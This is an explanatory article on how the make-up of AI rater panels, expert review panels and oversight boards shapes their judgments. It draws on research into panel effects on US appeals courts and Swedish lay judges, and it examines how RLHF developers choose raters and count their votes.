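# How the make-up of rater panels and AI oversight boards changes their judgments

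## Where people judge AI in groups, and three ways the mix can matter

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems in groups. Paid workers compare a chatbot's answers so that its developer can train the next version. Academics grade AI companies on safety. Boards of outside experts rule on what a platform should have done with an AI-generated video. Each group combines its members' judgments into one result, and someone chose those members. A composition effect is any change in the result that comes from who the members are. The best-known example comes from American federal appeals courts, where three judges from a larger bench decide an appeal. Scholars have asked since at least the 1960s how much the outcome depends on which three judges hear the case.

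A panel is the set of people whose judgments of one item or case produce a single result, and the pool is everyone who could have served on it. The members don't have to meet, so three strangers in three countries who each mark the same answer "harmful" or "not harmful" are a panel, just like three judges who hear a case together.

### Raters, reviewers and boards

Raters are people whom a developer or researcher pays or invites to judge AI outputs; many papers call them annotators or labelers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Developers usually buy the work from specialist vendors, and a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Lambert calls this data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. Outsiders often can't find out the make-up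 of a commercial rater pool. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, notes that Google's first report on its Gemini models mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but leaves it unclear whether those included the collection of preferences.

Raters also test finished systems. For *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, panels of three people with professional experience of the relevant software checked a sample of outputs. Two panelists rated each output, and the third settled any disagreement.

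Expert review panels are much smaller. Seven specialists graded nine companies in six domains for the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on the industry from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. It concedes that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments", and it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how a different panel would have ranked the companies.

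Standing boards decide a stream of cases over years. The leading example is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its members are outside experts and civic leaders, and Meta cannot fire them. The board gives each case to a panel of five (Fortune, 2021), and Meta must carry out the decisions (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). In one 2026 case, the board overturned Meta's choice to leave up a reportedly AI-generated sexualized video impersonating a woman. The board oversees social media, but its *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to companies that build AI, argues for independent oversight of AI itself. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, board member Nossel (2026) draws on her experience there to assess what such oversight would need.

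### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Raters' judgments have their widest reach through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps:

1. Raters compare several outputs of the model by some criterion, for example which is less harmful.
2. If more than one rater judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, perhaps by majority rule.
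3. The developer uses the combined judgments to build a reward model, a second model that can score any new output.
4. The developer trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The developer chooses the raters at step 1, and step 2 determines how much each rater's judgments count. No new human judgments are added after that, but a reward model built on a few thousand comparisons then scores answers that no rater saw. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, drop the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the choice of raters matters no less.

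Much of the detail in raters' judgments can be lost at step 2. Lambert notes that in some of Anthropic's early work, raters compared each pair of answers on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers for the reward model. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recounts that NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset at first contained only the mean score of five raters, and that a later release added the individual ratings. A mean of 3 could come from five raters who all chose 3, or from two who chose 1, one who chose 3 and two who chose 5, and only the individual ratings distinguish these cases.

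In at least one experiment, the mix of raters at step 1 affected the trained model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on feedback from liberal raters scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on feedback from conservative raters, and models trained on feedback from White raters scored 4.7 points better than those trained on feedback from Black raters. On toxicity, models trained on feedback from female raters scored 3.4 points better than those trained on feedback from male raters. These differences are modest and involve only gender-related prompts, but the raters were what varied between the models.

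### Counting, influence and assignment

A composition effect can arise in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A counting effect comes only from adding up people's independent votes. Adding strict raters to a panel makes the panel stricter, even if none of them knows the others exist. The same goes for averages. If all seven of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade a domain, replacing one with someone who grades a company a full letter lower reduces that company's domain score by a seventh of a grade point, or about 0.14. For comparison, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were 0.01 apart in the overall table.

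A panel effect is a change in one member's vote caused by who the other members are or how they vote. The term comes from research on courts. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, used it for the possibility that a judge votes differently depending on which party's president appointed the other two judges. Her colleagues might persuade her, or she might decide that a dissent is not worth the trouble. In groups that talk, like-minded members may also push one another toward a more extreme view, which psychologists call group polarization. Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, separates panel effects from "preference aggregation", his name for what counting votes alone would produce.

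An assignment effect is a change in results caused by which members of a fixed pool judge which items. It is the least obvious of the three, because the pool, everyone's workload and the number of judgments per item can all stay the same. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, explain it with two raters. Alice is more likely than Bob to call a health answer unsafe and less likely to call a political answer unsafe. Each has time to judge one answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each rater flags an answer with probability 0.8 on the topic they are strict about and 0.3 on the other. If Alice gets politics and Bob gets health, the developer should expect 0.6 flags on the two answers. If they swap tasks, the expected number is 1.6. Both raters are honest in either case, and if they belong to the same demographic group, a check of the panel's demographics would not reveal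 a problem.

Raters who work alone can produce counting and assignment effects but not panel effects, since they never see colleagues to react to. But raters who score separately sometimes still discuss the task. The raters for *EvoCowork* submitted their ratings before seeing each other's, but they had all already discussed the scoring rubric's wording. Coyne recounts that OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. Conversations like these can make raters' votes more alike before any voting starts.

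The Future of Life Institute's panel is open to counting effects, and also to assignment effects because its experts graded only the domains relevant to their expertise. The institute's account of the grading doesn't mention any discussion among the reviewers, and if there was none, there could be no panel effect. All three effects can occur on a standing board whose members confer, because someone picks the five who hear the case, their leanings add up, and they can change one another's minds. Courts of appeals remove much of the assignment problem by placing judges on panels almost at random.

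### The same answer before four panels

Sunstein and colleagues used a short calculation about judges to separate the effect of counting votes from the effect of panel members influencing each other. The calculation applies equally well to raters. Suppose type A raters flag a particular chatbot answer as harmful with probability 0.7, and type B raters flag it with probability 0.4. Three raters vote independently, and the panel flags the answer if at least two of them do.

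| Panel | Probability of at least two flags | Panel flags the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 78.4% |
| AAB | 0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 65.8% |
| ABB | 0.4² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 49.6% |
| BBB | 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 | 35.2% |

In the AAB row, the first term covers the case where both A raters flag the answer, which makes a majority whatever B does. The second term covers the two cases where only one A rater flags it and B does too.

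The gap between AAA and BBB is 43.2 percentage points, the difference between 78.4% and 35.2%. In relative terms, 78.4% is 123% higher than 35.2%. Percentage points are usually the safer unit when rates start low. In one test by Liu and colleagues, reassigning raters alone raised the share of answers that a trained model flagged from 0% to 5.02%, a rise of 5.02 points. The relative change is undefined because the starting rate was zero.

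Individual A and B raters differ by only 30 points, so majority voting has widened the gap. With five-member panels, the gap between all-A and all-B panels grows to about 52 points (83.7% against 31.7%). Replacing one member of a three-person panel has a smaller effect, because one vote changes the result only when the other two split. Two A raters split 42% of the time, so changing the panel from AAA to AAB lowers the flag rate by 0.42 × 30, or 12.6 points.

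The raters in this example don't influence each other, and each A rater flags the answer with probability 0.7 whoever else is on the panel. So even a large gap between panels with different mixes doesn't by itself prove a panel effect. The gap has to be larger than adding up independent votes would produce. Sunstein and colleagues found this in the courts they studied, where they observed a gap of 35 points against a predicted 23.

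It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and miss influence because the panel's result stays the same. Suppose that the B rater on an AAB panel gives in whenever the two A raters agree, and votes as before when they split. B now flags the answer 65.8% of the time instead of 40%, which is a very large panel effect. The panel's result does not change, because B gives in only when the two A raters have already decided it. To detect influence, researchers need individual votes and must compare how the same kind of member votes on panels with different members. AI developers can also ask a rater to judge the answer in private, which gives them a baseline that researchers who study appeals courts lack, since those judges never vote alone.

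The formula applies to a single answer, not to average flag rates across many answers. If all A raters flag the same 70% of a set of answers, an AAA panel will also flag 70% of the set, not the 78.4% the formula gives. Using average rates in the formula can therefore produce the wrong baseline, and the error may be mistaken for influence.

### Majority labels, average scores and agreement

An item's majority label is the verdict that most of a panel's raters gave, and it can change depending on who is on the panel. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who answered most inconsistently, and the majority label on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The mix of careful and careless raters therefore matters, as well as the political and demographic mix.

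Averages have a similar weakness when the roster of reviewers changes over time. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews and was scored by human reviewers from March to August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The stricter reviewer joined in May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on, which was enough by itself to lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw scores flattened out, but after adjusting for who was scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. A manager reading the raw scores would have missed most of that improvement because the mix of reviewers had changed.

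Inter-rater agreement measures how often raters give the same item the same judgment. The usual statistics, including Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For example, two raters who each flag half of all answers would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, they have gained 30 of the possible 50 percentage points above chance, so their kappa is 0.6. On toxicity, Ali and colleagues found alphas between 0.33 and 0.44 *within* each of their groups, which means that liberals disagreed a good deal with other liberals, and women with other women. Real raters are much less uniform than the A's and B's in the example, and most of a rater's individual judgments can't be predicted from their group.

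Agreement depends partly on the mix of raters, though developers often treat high agreement as a sign of good data. For the answer in the example, two A raters agree 58% of the time, while an A and a B rater agree only 46% of the time. A developer could therefore raise the agreement rate by dropping every B rater from the pool. That would make the panel stricter, but the higher agreement would not be evidence that the panel was more accurate.

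## What judges on mixed and one-party panels do

Most of what researchers know about how panel members change one another's votes comes from the US federal courts of appeals. Twelve regional courts, called circuits, hear appeals from trial courts and government agencies, and three judges decide nearly every case by majority vote. Their ruling is usually final because the Supreme Court takes so few cases. The judges serve for life, and each circuit rotates them through panels by a procedure that resembles a lottery. As in an experiment on influence in small groups, each judge therefore sits with many different pairs of colleagues, on cases that should be similar on average, and her votes are recorded.

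Researchers also need a measure of each judge's leaning that doesn't depend on the votes they are trying to explain. They nearly always use the party of the president who appointed the judge. This measure is crude, because presidents occasionally appoint someone from the other party and two appointees of the same president can think quite differently. But it is available for every judge, and researchers can agree on how to code it. In this literature, a "Democratic appointee" is a judge whom a Democratic president chose, whatever the judge's own politics. A one-sided panel has three judges appointed by presidents of the same party.

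### Three hypotheses and 14,874 votes

Sunstein and colleagues tested three hypotheses. The first, ideological voting, is that Democratic and Republican appointees vote differently on contested issues. The second, dampening, is that a judge votes less in line with her own leaning when both colleagues come from the other party. The third, amplification, is that a judge votes more in line with her own leaning when both colleagues share it.

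The study covered 4,958 published decisions, and the 14,874 individual votes in them, in thirteen areas of law, from abortion and affirmative action to industry challenges to environmental rules. It left out unpublished decisions, which tend to be easy cases where judges are expected to agree. A mechanical rule classified each vote as liberal or conservative. In a sex discrimination case, for example, a vote to give the plaintiff any relief counted as liberal.

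Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels was wider. Panels with three Democratic appointees ruled liberally 61% of the time, those with two 50%, those with one 39%, and those with none 34%.

Counting alone could produce a slope like this, so the evidence of influence has to come from individual votes. These are the shares of liberal votes in the areas where the parties differed:

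| Judge | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |

A Democratic appointee's share of liberal votes rises by 18 points from the first column to the last, and a Republican appointee's rises by 14. The two parties are 16 points apart in the middle column, so the colleagues' party predicted a vote about as well as the judge's own party did. A Democratic appointee who sat with two Republican appointees cast liberal votes about as often (45%) as a Republican appointee who sat with two Democratic ones (44%).

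In affirmative action cases, Republican appointees voted to uphold a program 37% of the time on all-Republican panels and 65% of the time when both colleagues were Democratic appointees. In sex discrimination cases, Democratic appointees voted for the plaintiff 75% of the time on all-Democratic panels and no more than 50% of the time on any mixed panel.

Five areas did not follow this pattern. In criminal appeals, property-rights cases and challenges to the reach of Congress's power over commerce, the parties barely differed, so there was no party gap for a panel's make-up to dampen or amplify. Either precedent settled those cases or judges of both parties agreed about them, and we can't tell which from the votes. In abortion and death penalty cases, the parties differed by more than 20 points, but the other judges on the panel made almost no difference to how a judge voted. Democratic appointees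 cast pro-choice votes 68% of the time beside two Republican appointees and 73% of the time beside two Democratic ones. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to judges caring enough about these issues to vote the same way whoever sits with them. If that is right, a panel's mix affects the outcome on such issues only by determining which side has more votes.

### Larger samples and a changing bench

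Sunstein and colleagues studied thirteen areas that they expected to be contentious. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, dropped that restriction and analyzed about 650,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including unpublished ones. The panel's party make-up helped predict the outcome in categories that cover more than 90% of all cases. Panels with more Democratic appointees ruled more often for the side that looked weaker, and were less inclined to defer to the lower court when the sides looked equal.

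Party differences between panels can be widespread but small. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) estimates how often panels overturn trial judges. In published cases after 2000, all-Republican panels reversed about 39% of rulings by trial judges nominated by Republican presidents, and all-Democratic panels reversed about 9 percentage points more. For trial judges nominated by Democratic presidents, the difference between the panels was 6 points.

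The newest figures come from *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, 2026), which used a language model to code published decisions as liberal or conservative. Across 32,771 panels from 2017 to 2025, each additional Republican appointee raised the share of conservative outcomes by about 7 points. In a longer series starting in 1925, panels of different make-up decided much alike until the middle of the century and began to diverge in the 1970s. By the 2020s, panels of three Republican appointees and panels of three Democratic appointees were more than 20 points apart. The effect grew as the two parties' appointees grew apart, so its size isn't a fixed property of three-person groups.

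One-party panels are also less common than the headline numbers might suggest. Control of the White House has changed hands often enough in the past half century that most panels include at least one appointee of each party, as Kastellec found.

These larger samples show that outcomes vary with composition, but not why.

### The price of dissent

The simplest explanation for the shifts in individual votes is that a judge who dissents has to write an opinion, may annoy people she will work with for decades, and almost never changes the result. Sunstein and colleagues call going along with the panel "collegial concurrence," whether the judge has come to agree or has decided that dissenting isn't worth the trouble.

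Judges do seem to feel the burden of dissenting. In *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, Larsen and Devins (2026) note that appeals judges have always been more reluctant than Supreme Court justices to write separately, and link this to the design and customs of their courts. In *Left, Right, and Center*, Spitzer and Talley (2011) review research that found fewer dissents in circuits with heavier caseloads and more in larger circuits, where any two judges presumably sit together less often. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's counts for 2017 to 2025 work out to about 7 dissents per 100 majority opinions.

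One might expect going along to produce dampening only. In fact it can produce amplification as well. Return to the raters who flag an answer with probability 0.7 (type A) or 0.4 (type B). Suppose each member of a three-person panel forms an independent view, the majority decides, and anyone on the losing side then signs the majority's verdict. Every member's recorded vote now equals the panel's result:

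| Member | With two B's | With one of each | With two A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded flags | 49.6% | 65.8% | 78.4% |
| B, recorded flags | 35.2% | 49.6% | 65.8% |

This follows the same stepped pattern as the judges' votes, even though no one on these panels has persuaded anyone else. Every panel also reaches the result that counting alone would give.

Fischman (2015), in *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, gives empirical evidence for this reading. Earlier researchers had measured how a judge's vote varied with her colleagues' characteristics, such as party, gender or race. Fischman argued that they should look at the colleagues' votes instead. He reanalyzed 11 earlier studies and added three new data sets. In almost every type of case, each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way. This pattern accounted for nearly all the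 apparent influence of colleagues' party, gender and race.

On this account, a Democratic-appointed colleague affects a judge's vote because she is more likely to vote liberal herself. If she is 16 percentage points more likely to do so than a Republican appointee, having her on the panel instead should make the other judge about 6 points more likely to vote liberal, which is about 40% of that difference. The steps in the table of judges' votes range from 5 to 12 points, so this rough estimate is the right order of magnitude.

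The near-uniformity Fischman found is hard to explain if judges mainly persuade one another. Arguments should work better in some kinds of case than in others, and a colleague's personal experience should count for more in a harassment case than in a contract dispute. A strong norm of consensus would have much the same effect in every kind of case. Fischman's result doesn't rule out persuasion, since a persuaded judge also votes with her colleagues, but it does make a shift in votes weak evidence of a change of mind.

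It also weakens the comparison between the 23-point gap that counting predicted and the 35-point gap that Sunstein and colleagues observed. They based the prediction on recorded votes, which were 34% liberal for Republican appointees and 50% for Democratic ones. If judges on mixed panels often go along with their colleagues, their recorded votes understate how far apart their private views are. If the private figures were 36% and 59%, for example, counting alone would produce liberal rulings 30%, 40%, 52% and 63% of the time as the number of Democratic appointees rises from none to three, close to the observed 29%, 36%, 49% and 64%. Sunstein and colleagues caution that nobody has a clean measure of the "true" difference between the parties.

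By Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's counts, judges appointed by President Trump wrote about 15 dissents for every 100 majority opinions, compared with about 4 for other Republican appointees. When they sat with two Democratic appointees, this greater willingness to dissent changed the recorded votes but not the outcomes. They voted conservatively about 4 percentage points more often than other Republican appointees did in that position, but their panels' decisions were no more conservative.

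### Explanations that go beyond consensus

Sunstein and colleagues suggest that group polarization helps explain how one-party panels vote. Three like-minded judges hear mostly arguments for the view they already hold, and each grows more confident because the others agree. This is plausible, and psychologists have observed it in discussion experiments. But those experiments record people's views before and after they talk, while a court records only the final vote. Since vote counting and judges going along with their colleagues can amplify judges' leanings on their own, the court data add little independent support for polarization.

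There is a stronger case that a lone member can act as a whistleblower. Cross and Tiller proposed in 1998 that an outnumbered judge can threaten to expose a majority that is bending the law, and that the threat may be enough to stop it. They examined 170 cases in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. At the time, Supreme Court doctrine required judges to uphold any reasonable reading. Sunstein and colleagues report that, when Republican appointees would be expected to oppose the agency on political grounds, all-Republican panels upheld it 33% of the time, while panels with one Democratic appointee upheld it 62% of the time.

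The third judge's vote alone is unlikely to explain that difference. It decides the result only when the other two judges split, and two judges who vote independently and have the same leaning split at most half the time. For that vote to move the result by 29 points, a Democratic appointee would have to be at least 58 points more likely than a Republican one to uphold the agency. The largest party gap in any of Sunstein and colleagues' thirteen areas was 26 points. However, the sample behind the 29-point difference is small and comes from a single court that specializes in such cases. A colleague can also expose a majority for breaking a legal rule only if the rule is clear enough to show that the majority broke it.

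A threat to dissent works best when a higher court might act on it. All the active judges of a circuit can rehear a panel's case together, and the Supreme Court can review it. In *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Kastellec predicted that a lone judge would therefore have more influence when her views matched those of the higher courts. The Supreme Court was conservative in the years he studied, so a lone Republican appointee should have moved Democratic majorities more than a lone Democratic appointee moved Republican ones. Thousands of votes fit that prediction. The effect was largest for Democratic majorities in circuits that Republican appointees controlled, where both the full circuit and the Supreme Court were likely to side with the lone judge.

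Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, studied sex discrimination cases and reached a partly different answer. She found no sign that judges were trying to provoke or avoid Supreme Court review. But judges on mixed panels, both the lone member and the majority, voted differently depending on which way the rest of their circuit leaned. Kastellec objects that she tested the influence of the circuit and of the Supreme Court in separate models, although judges may respond to both at once. Both studies find that the wider circuit matters, which a simple habit of going along with one's colleagues would not explain.

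Spitzer and Talley offer an explanation based on effort. In their mathematical model, each judge decides how much work to put into learning about a case. On a one-sided panel, everyone may be content with the likely result, so nobody looks further. A judge who expects to be outvoted has more to gain from investigating, because a new fact might persuade the colleague in the middle. She investigates, the others learn what she found, and the majority moves slightly toward her position. When Spitzer and Talley calibrate the model to real data, it reproduces the voting patterns. The consensus account reproduces them too, so the fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

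Direct evidence that judges influence colleagues by sharing information is mixed. Spitzer and Talley cite a study by Boyd, Epstein and Martin of gender effects in thirteen areas of law. A female colleague changed men's votes in only one area, sex discrimination in employment, where she might well know something they didn't. But Sunstein and colleagues found that neither a judge's own gender nor the gender of the other judges on the panel predicted votes in their sexual harassment cases, and Fischman attributes nearly all such gender effects to the colleagues' votes.

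Professional expertise may be a better test, since an expert's main asset is her knowledge. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, studied antitrust, environmental, securities and search-and-seizure cases, and identified specialists by the opinions judges write. In their own field, specialists voted more ideologically than generalists, and generalists who sat with a specialist moved toward her position. Further checks suggested that the judges were exchanging information and not simply trading votes, though Miller and Curry acknowledge that observational data can't establish the cause. Seating an expert beside non-experts therefore risks spreading her leaning along with her knowledge.

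Vote counts may also miss the influence judges have on an opinion's reasoning. Choi and Gulati, in *Trading Votes for Reasoning*, consider a bargain in which a judge gives up her vote in return for a say in how the opinion argues the case. That say could matter more than the vote, because later courts follow the reasoning. *Panel Effects and Opinion Crafting in the US Courts of Appeals* (2022) examined search-and-seizure opinions from 1953 to 2010 and found that colleagues from the other party influence how judges draft opinions as well as how they vote.

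### Party-appointed lay judges in Gothenburg

A Swedish study comes closer than any of the American ones to separating a member's own vote from her influence on the other members. In Sweden, one professional judge and three lay judges decide serious criminal cases. Political parties nominate the lay judges in proportion to their local representation, and the court assigns them to cases more or less at random. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) covers more than 950 cases of crimes against persons that the Gothenburg District Court decided between 2009 and 2012. Verdicts there need not be unanimous, and the case files name any dissenters.

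Having a lay judge from the far-right Sweden Democrats on the panel raised the chance of conviction by 17 percentage points for defendants with Arabic-sounding names. Having one from the Left Party, which has a feminist platform, raised it by 14 points when the victim was a woman. These effects match specific positions in each party's program, and a general label such as "tough on crime" would not have predicted the Left Party effect.

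Anwar and colleagues then simulated the verdicts that would have resulted if lay judges had affected outcomes only through their own votes, and most of the effect remained. Left Party and Sweden Democrat members also drew more centrist colleagues toward their positions, especially inexperienced ones, but much of this was colleagues switching votes that couldn't change the verdict. The real courts produced many more unanimous verdicts than the simulation did. At least a third of Left Party members' influence on colleagues could have decided a case, compared with almost none of the Sweden Democrats' influence.

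The study supports Fischman's view that much apparent influence is reluctance to dissent, though it also shows that some influence is real. In practice, this means one member with a strong leaning can change a panel's results considerably without persuading anyone.

### Doubts about the lottery and the method

The American studies depend on random assignment, and Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, were the first to test it systematically. They compared more than 10,000 panels, drawn from all twelve circuits over five years, with over a billion simulated random ones. In several circuits, the mix of Republican and Democratic appointees differed from what random assignment would produce. They were roughly 97% confident that chance alone couldn't explain the overall result. They saw no sign of manipulation and pointed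 to ordinary scheduling factors, such as vacations, the preferences of semi-retired judges, and gaps between sittings.

Chilton and Levy distinguish between how a court forms panels and how cases reach them. A judge who never sits in August makes the panels less random, but that misleads researchers only if August's cases also differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. Cohen and Dehejia checked whether panels of different make-up received different kinds of cases and found that assignment looked random. Many studies also compare panels only within the same circuit and year, which removes differences between courts and between periods. The challenge is a good reason to run such checks, but it doesn't overturn the main findings.

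Judge Harry Edwards of the D.C. Circuit objects to this whole line of research. He and his colleague Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of that court, argued that law decides most appeals and that a judge's party is irrelevant to most outcomes. Fischman and Law's *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* quotes Edwards's complaint that researchers portray judges as "knee-jerk ideologues". Edwards and Michael Livermore also argue that the studies neglect how judges deliberate.

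The traditional view is partly right. Even in the contentious areas that Sunstein and colleagues chose, about half the votes of Democratic appointees were conservative and more than a third of the votes of Republican appointees were liberal. Cohen's results are evidence against the claim that party is irrelevant in ordinary cases, but they are compatible with law being the main influence on decisions. Defenders of the traditional view also cite the high rate of unanimous decisions, which is weak evidence of agreement if outvoted judges routinely sign the majority's opinion.

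The complaint about deliberation is harder to answer. Edwards, quoted by Kim, describes judging on a panel as "a process of dialogue, persuasion, and revision" that leads to better decisions. Votes can't show how much of this goes on. As Kim says, testing whether the decisions are better would require agreement on what makes one decision better than another. McCloud (2025), in *In Pursuit of Quality*, argues that panel effects do improve decisions and looks for ways to strengthen them. Cross and Tiller's result gives that argument some support, because a higher court's rule supplied a standard. Without such a standard, a more moderate ruling isn't necessarily more accurate.

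### Which conditions hold outside the courts

Five features of appeals courts seem to determine how large panel effects are. The panel must issue one joint ruling, each judge sees how the others intend to vote, dissenting takes effort and loses goodwill, the judges will meet again, and they can argue about the case. Nobody has tested these features by removing them one at a time in a real court, so their relative importance is uncertain. Fischman's result and the Gothenburg simulation suggest that the first three account for much of the effect, and the higher rate of dissent in larger circuits hints that the fourth matters too.

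| Condition | Raters who work alone | Reviewers who confer | Standing boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint ruling | No: the developer combines separate votes | Only if they must agree on one grade | Yes |
| Votes visible to colleagues | No | Usually, once discussion starts | Yes |
| Cost to dissent | Not from colleagues | Mostly social, and often small | Yes, more so if dissenters must write reasons |
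| Repeated dealings | No | Depends on whether the same group meets again | Yes, for years |
| Argument | No | Yes | Yes |

Raters who work alone meet none of the conditions, so the judges' 14-point and 18-point shifts can't be used to predict how they will behave. But a developer can discourage dissent even among raters who never talk to each other. If it pays or keeps raters according to how often they match the majority, a rater who expects to be in the minority has a reason to guess what the others will say. She then faces some of the same pressure as a judge deciding whether to dissent.

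Reviewers who confer but submit separate grades are an intermediate case. They can persuade one another, and an expert may move the others toward her view, as specialist judges do. But a reviewer who remains unconvinced can enter a different grade, which is far less work than writing a dissent.

Oversight boards resemble courts more closely than rater panels do. Five members of the Oversight Board confer on a case and produce one decision, as judges on an appeals panel do, and they can expect to work together again. A lone member could plausibly change what such a panel writes, or give way without leaving any trace of disagreement. The whistleblower effect also requires a written standard that the lone member can cite and someone outside the panel who might act on her dissent. On a board with vague rules and no one to review its rulings, members would still face pressure to agree, but a lone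 member could not check the majority in this way.

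## Deciding whose judgment is wanted: designers, experts or the public

The person assembling a panel has to decide what its judgments are for before recruiting anyone. A company that wants its own policy applied to thousands of answers needs different raters from one that wants to know whether those answers are medically safe. Coyne argues that developers rarely make this choice explicit, even though recruitment, instructions, quality checks and counting all depend on it.

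Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking her antidepressant. The chatbot replies with a friendly two-week schedule for cutting the dose and advises her to call her doctor if she feels worse. It doesn't mention that it is an AI. Of 100 raters who judge the answer, 60 call it harmful. How the developer should use this result depends on why it asked the raters.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne describes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, either about a fact or about a community's views. Under *authority*, raters decide on the public's behalf, and the designers have reason to follow the decision even if they disagree with it. Facts and community views call for different panels, so the three roles lead to four designs:

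| Purpose | Whom to recruit | What to ask about the antidepressant answer | Quality check | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Does this fit company policy? | Match with labels the designers wrote, or agreement among raters | One label, usually the majority's |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, could this schedule injure the user? | Agreement among raters | One label, usually the majority's |
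| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this answer unacceptable? | Neither of those checks | The share of raters who say yes |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should a chatbot be allowed to give this answer? | Neither of those checks | Open to argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

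If the company's policy forbids dosing schedules, then under extension the 60 raters who called the answer harmful are right, the other 40 are wrong, and the company can retrain or drop those 40. OpenAI ran InstructGPT roughly this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Raters chosen this way will probably resemble the designers in background and outlook. Coyne does not consider this a defect if the aim is only to reproduce the designers' judgment.

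Whether the schedule could injure the user doesn't depend on company policy or anyone's opinion, so a panel that supplies evidence about it needs people who know about antidepressants. The case for majority voting here is Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. But if they are so poorly informed that each is more likely to be wrong, their majority is even more likely to be wrong. Variety still helps, even if the panel doesn't match the population's proportions, because people in different situations notice different harms. Someone who has come off an antidepressant might spot a problem that a pharmacist misses.

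If the company wants to know what the community thinks, the finding is that 60% of raters chose "harmful". Reporting only the majority label would make a 60–40 split look the same as a 95–5 split. Dropping the raters who disagree with the rest would be like discarding poll respondents who hold the minority view.

Authority is the hardest role to justify, since nobody elected the raters. Coyne says the group has to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers have to consent to its decisions, much as a government can create an agency that then acts independently of it. He counts jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer choose which groups decide a label and in what proportions, as an example of this role. That seems generous, because a developer who can change the jury's make-up has not given up much control. Majority rule is also easier to defend when the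 losers on one question win on others, because a minority that loses every time has less reason to accept the result.

### When the purposes get mixed up

If raters are asked only "Is this answer harmful?", each has to guess which question the company means. Some of the 60 may have applied what they took to be company policy, some their medical knowledge, and some their own values. Coyne calls this fragmentation, and no rule for counting the votes can fix it afterward. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not specify whose standard to use. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

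A second failure, self-defeat, occurs when one step undoes another. A company might recruit a representative sample to learn the community's view of the antidepressant answer, then remove everyone who disagrees with its staff. Milder cases are common. In early work at Anthropic, for example, researchers let raters interpret "harmful" for themselves but also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed the researchers' judgments with the raters'. Coyne acknowledges that this may have been necessary in practice.

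The third failure is misattribution. A company might tell outsiders that experts or the public set its rules when its own staff selected, coached and overruled those people. If the antidepressant answer then injures someone, the company can blame its panel for decisions the company made itself.

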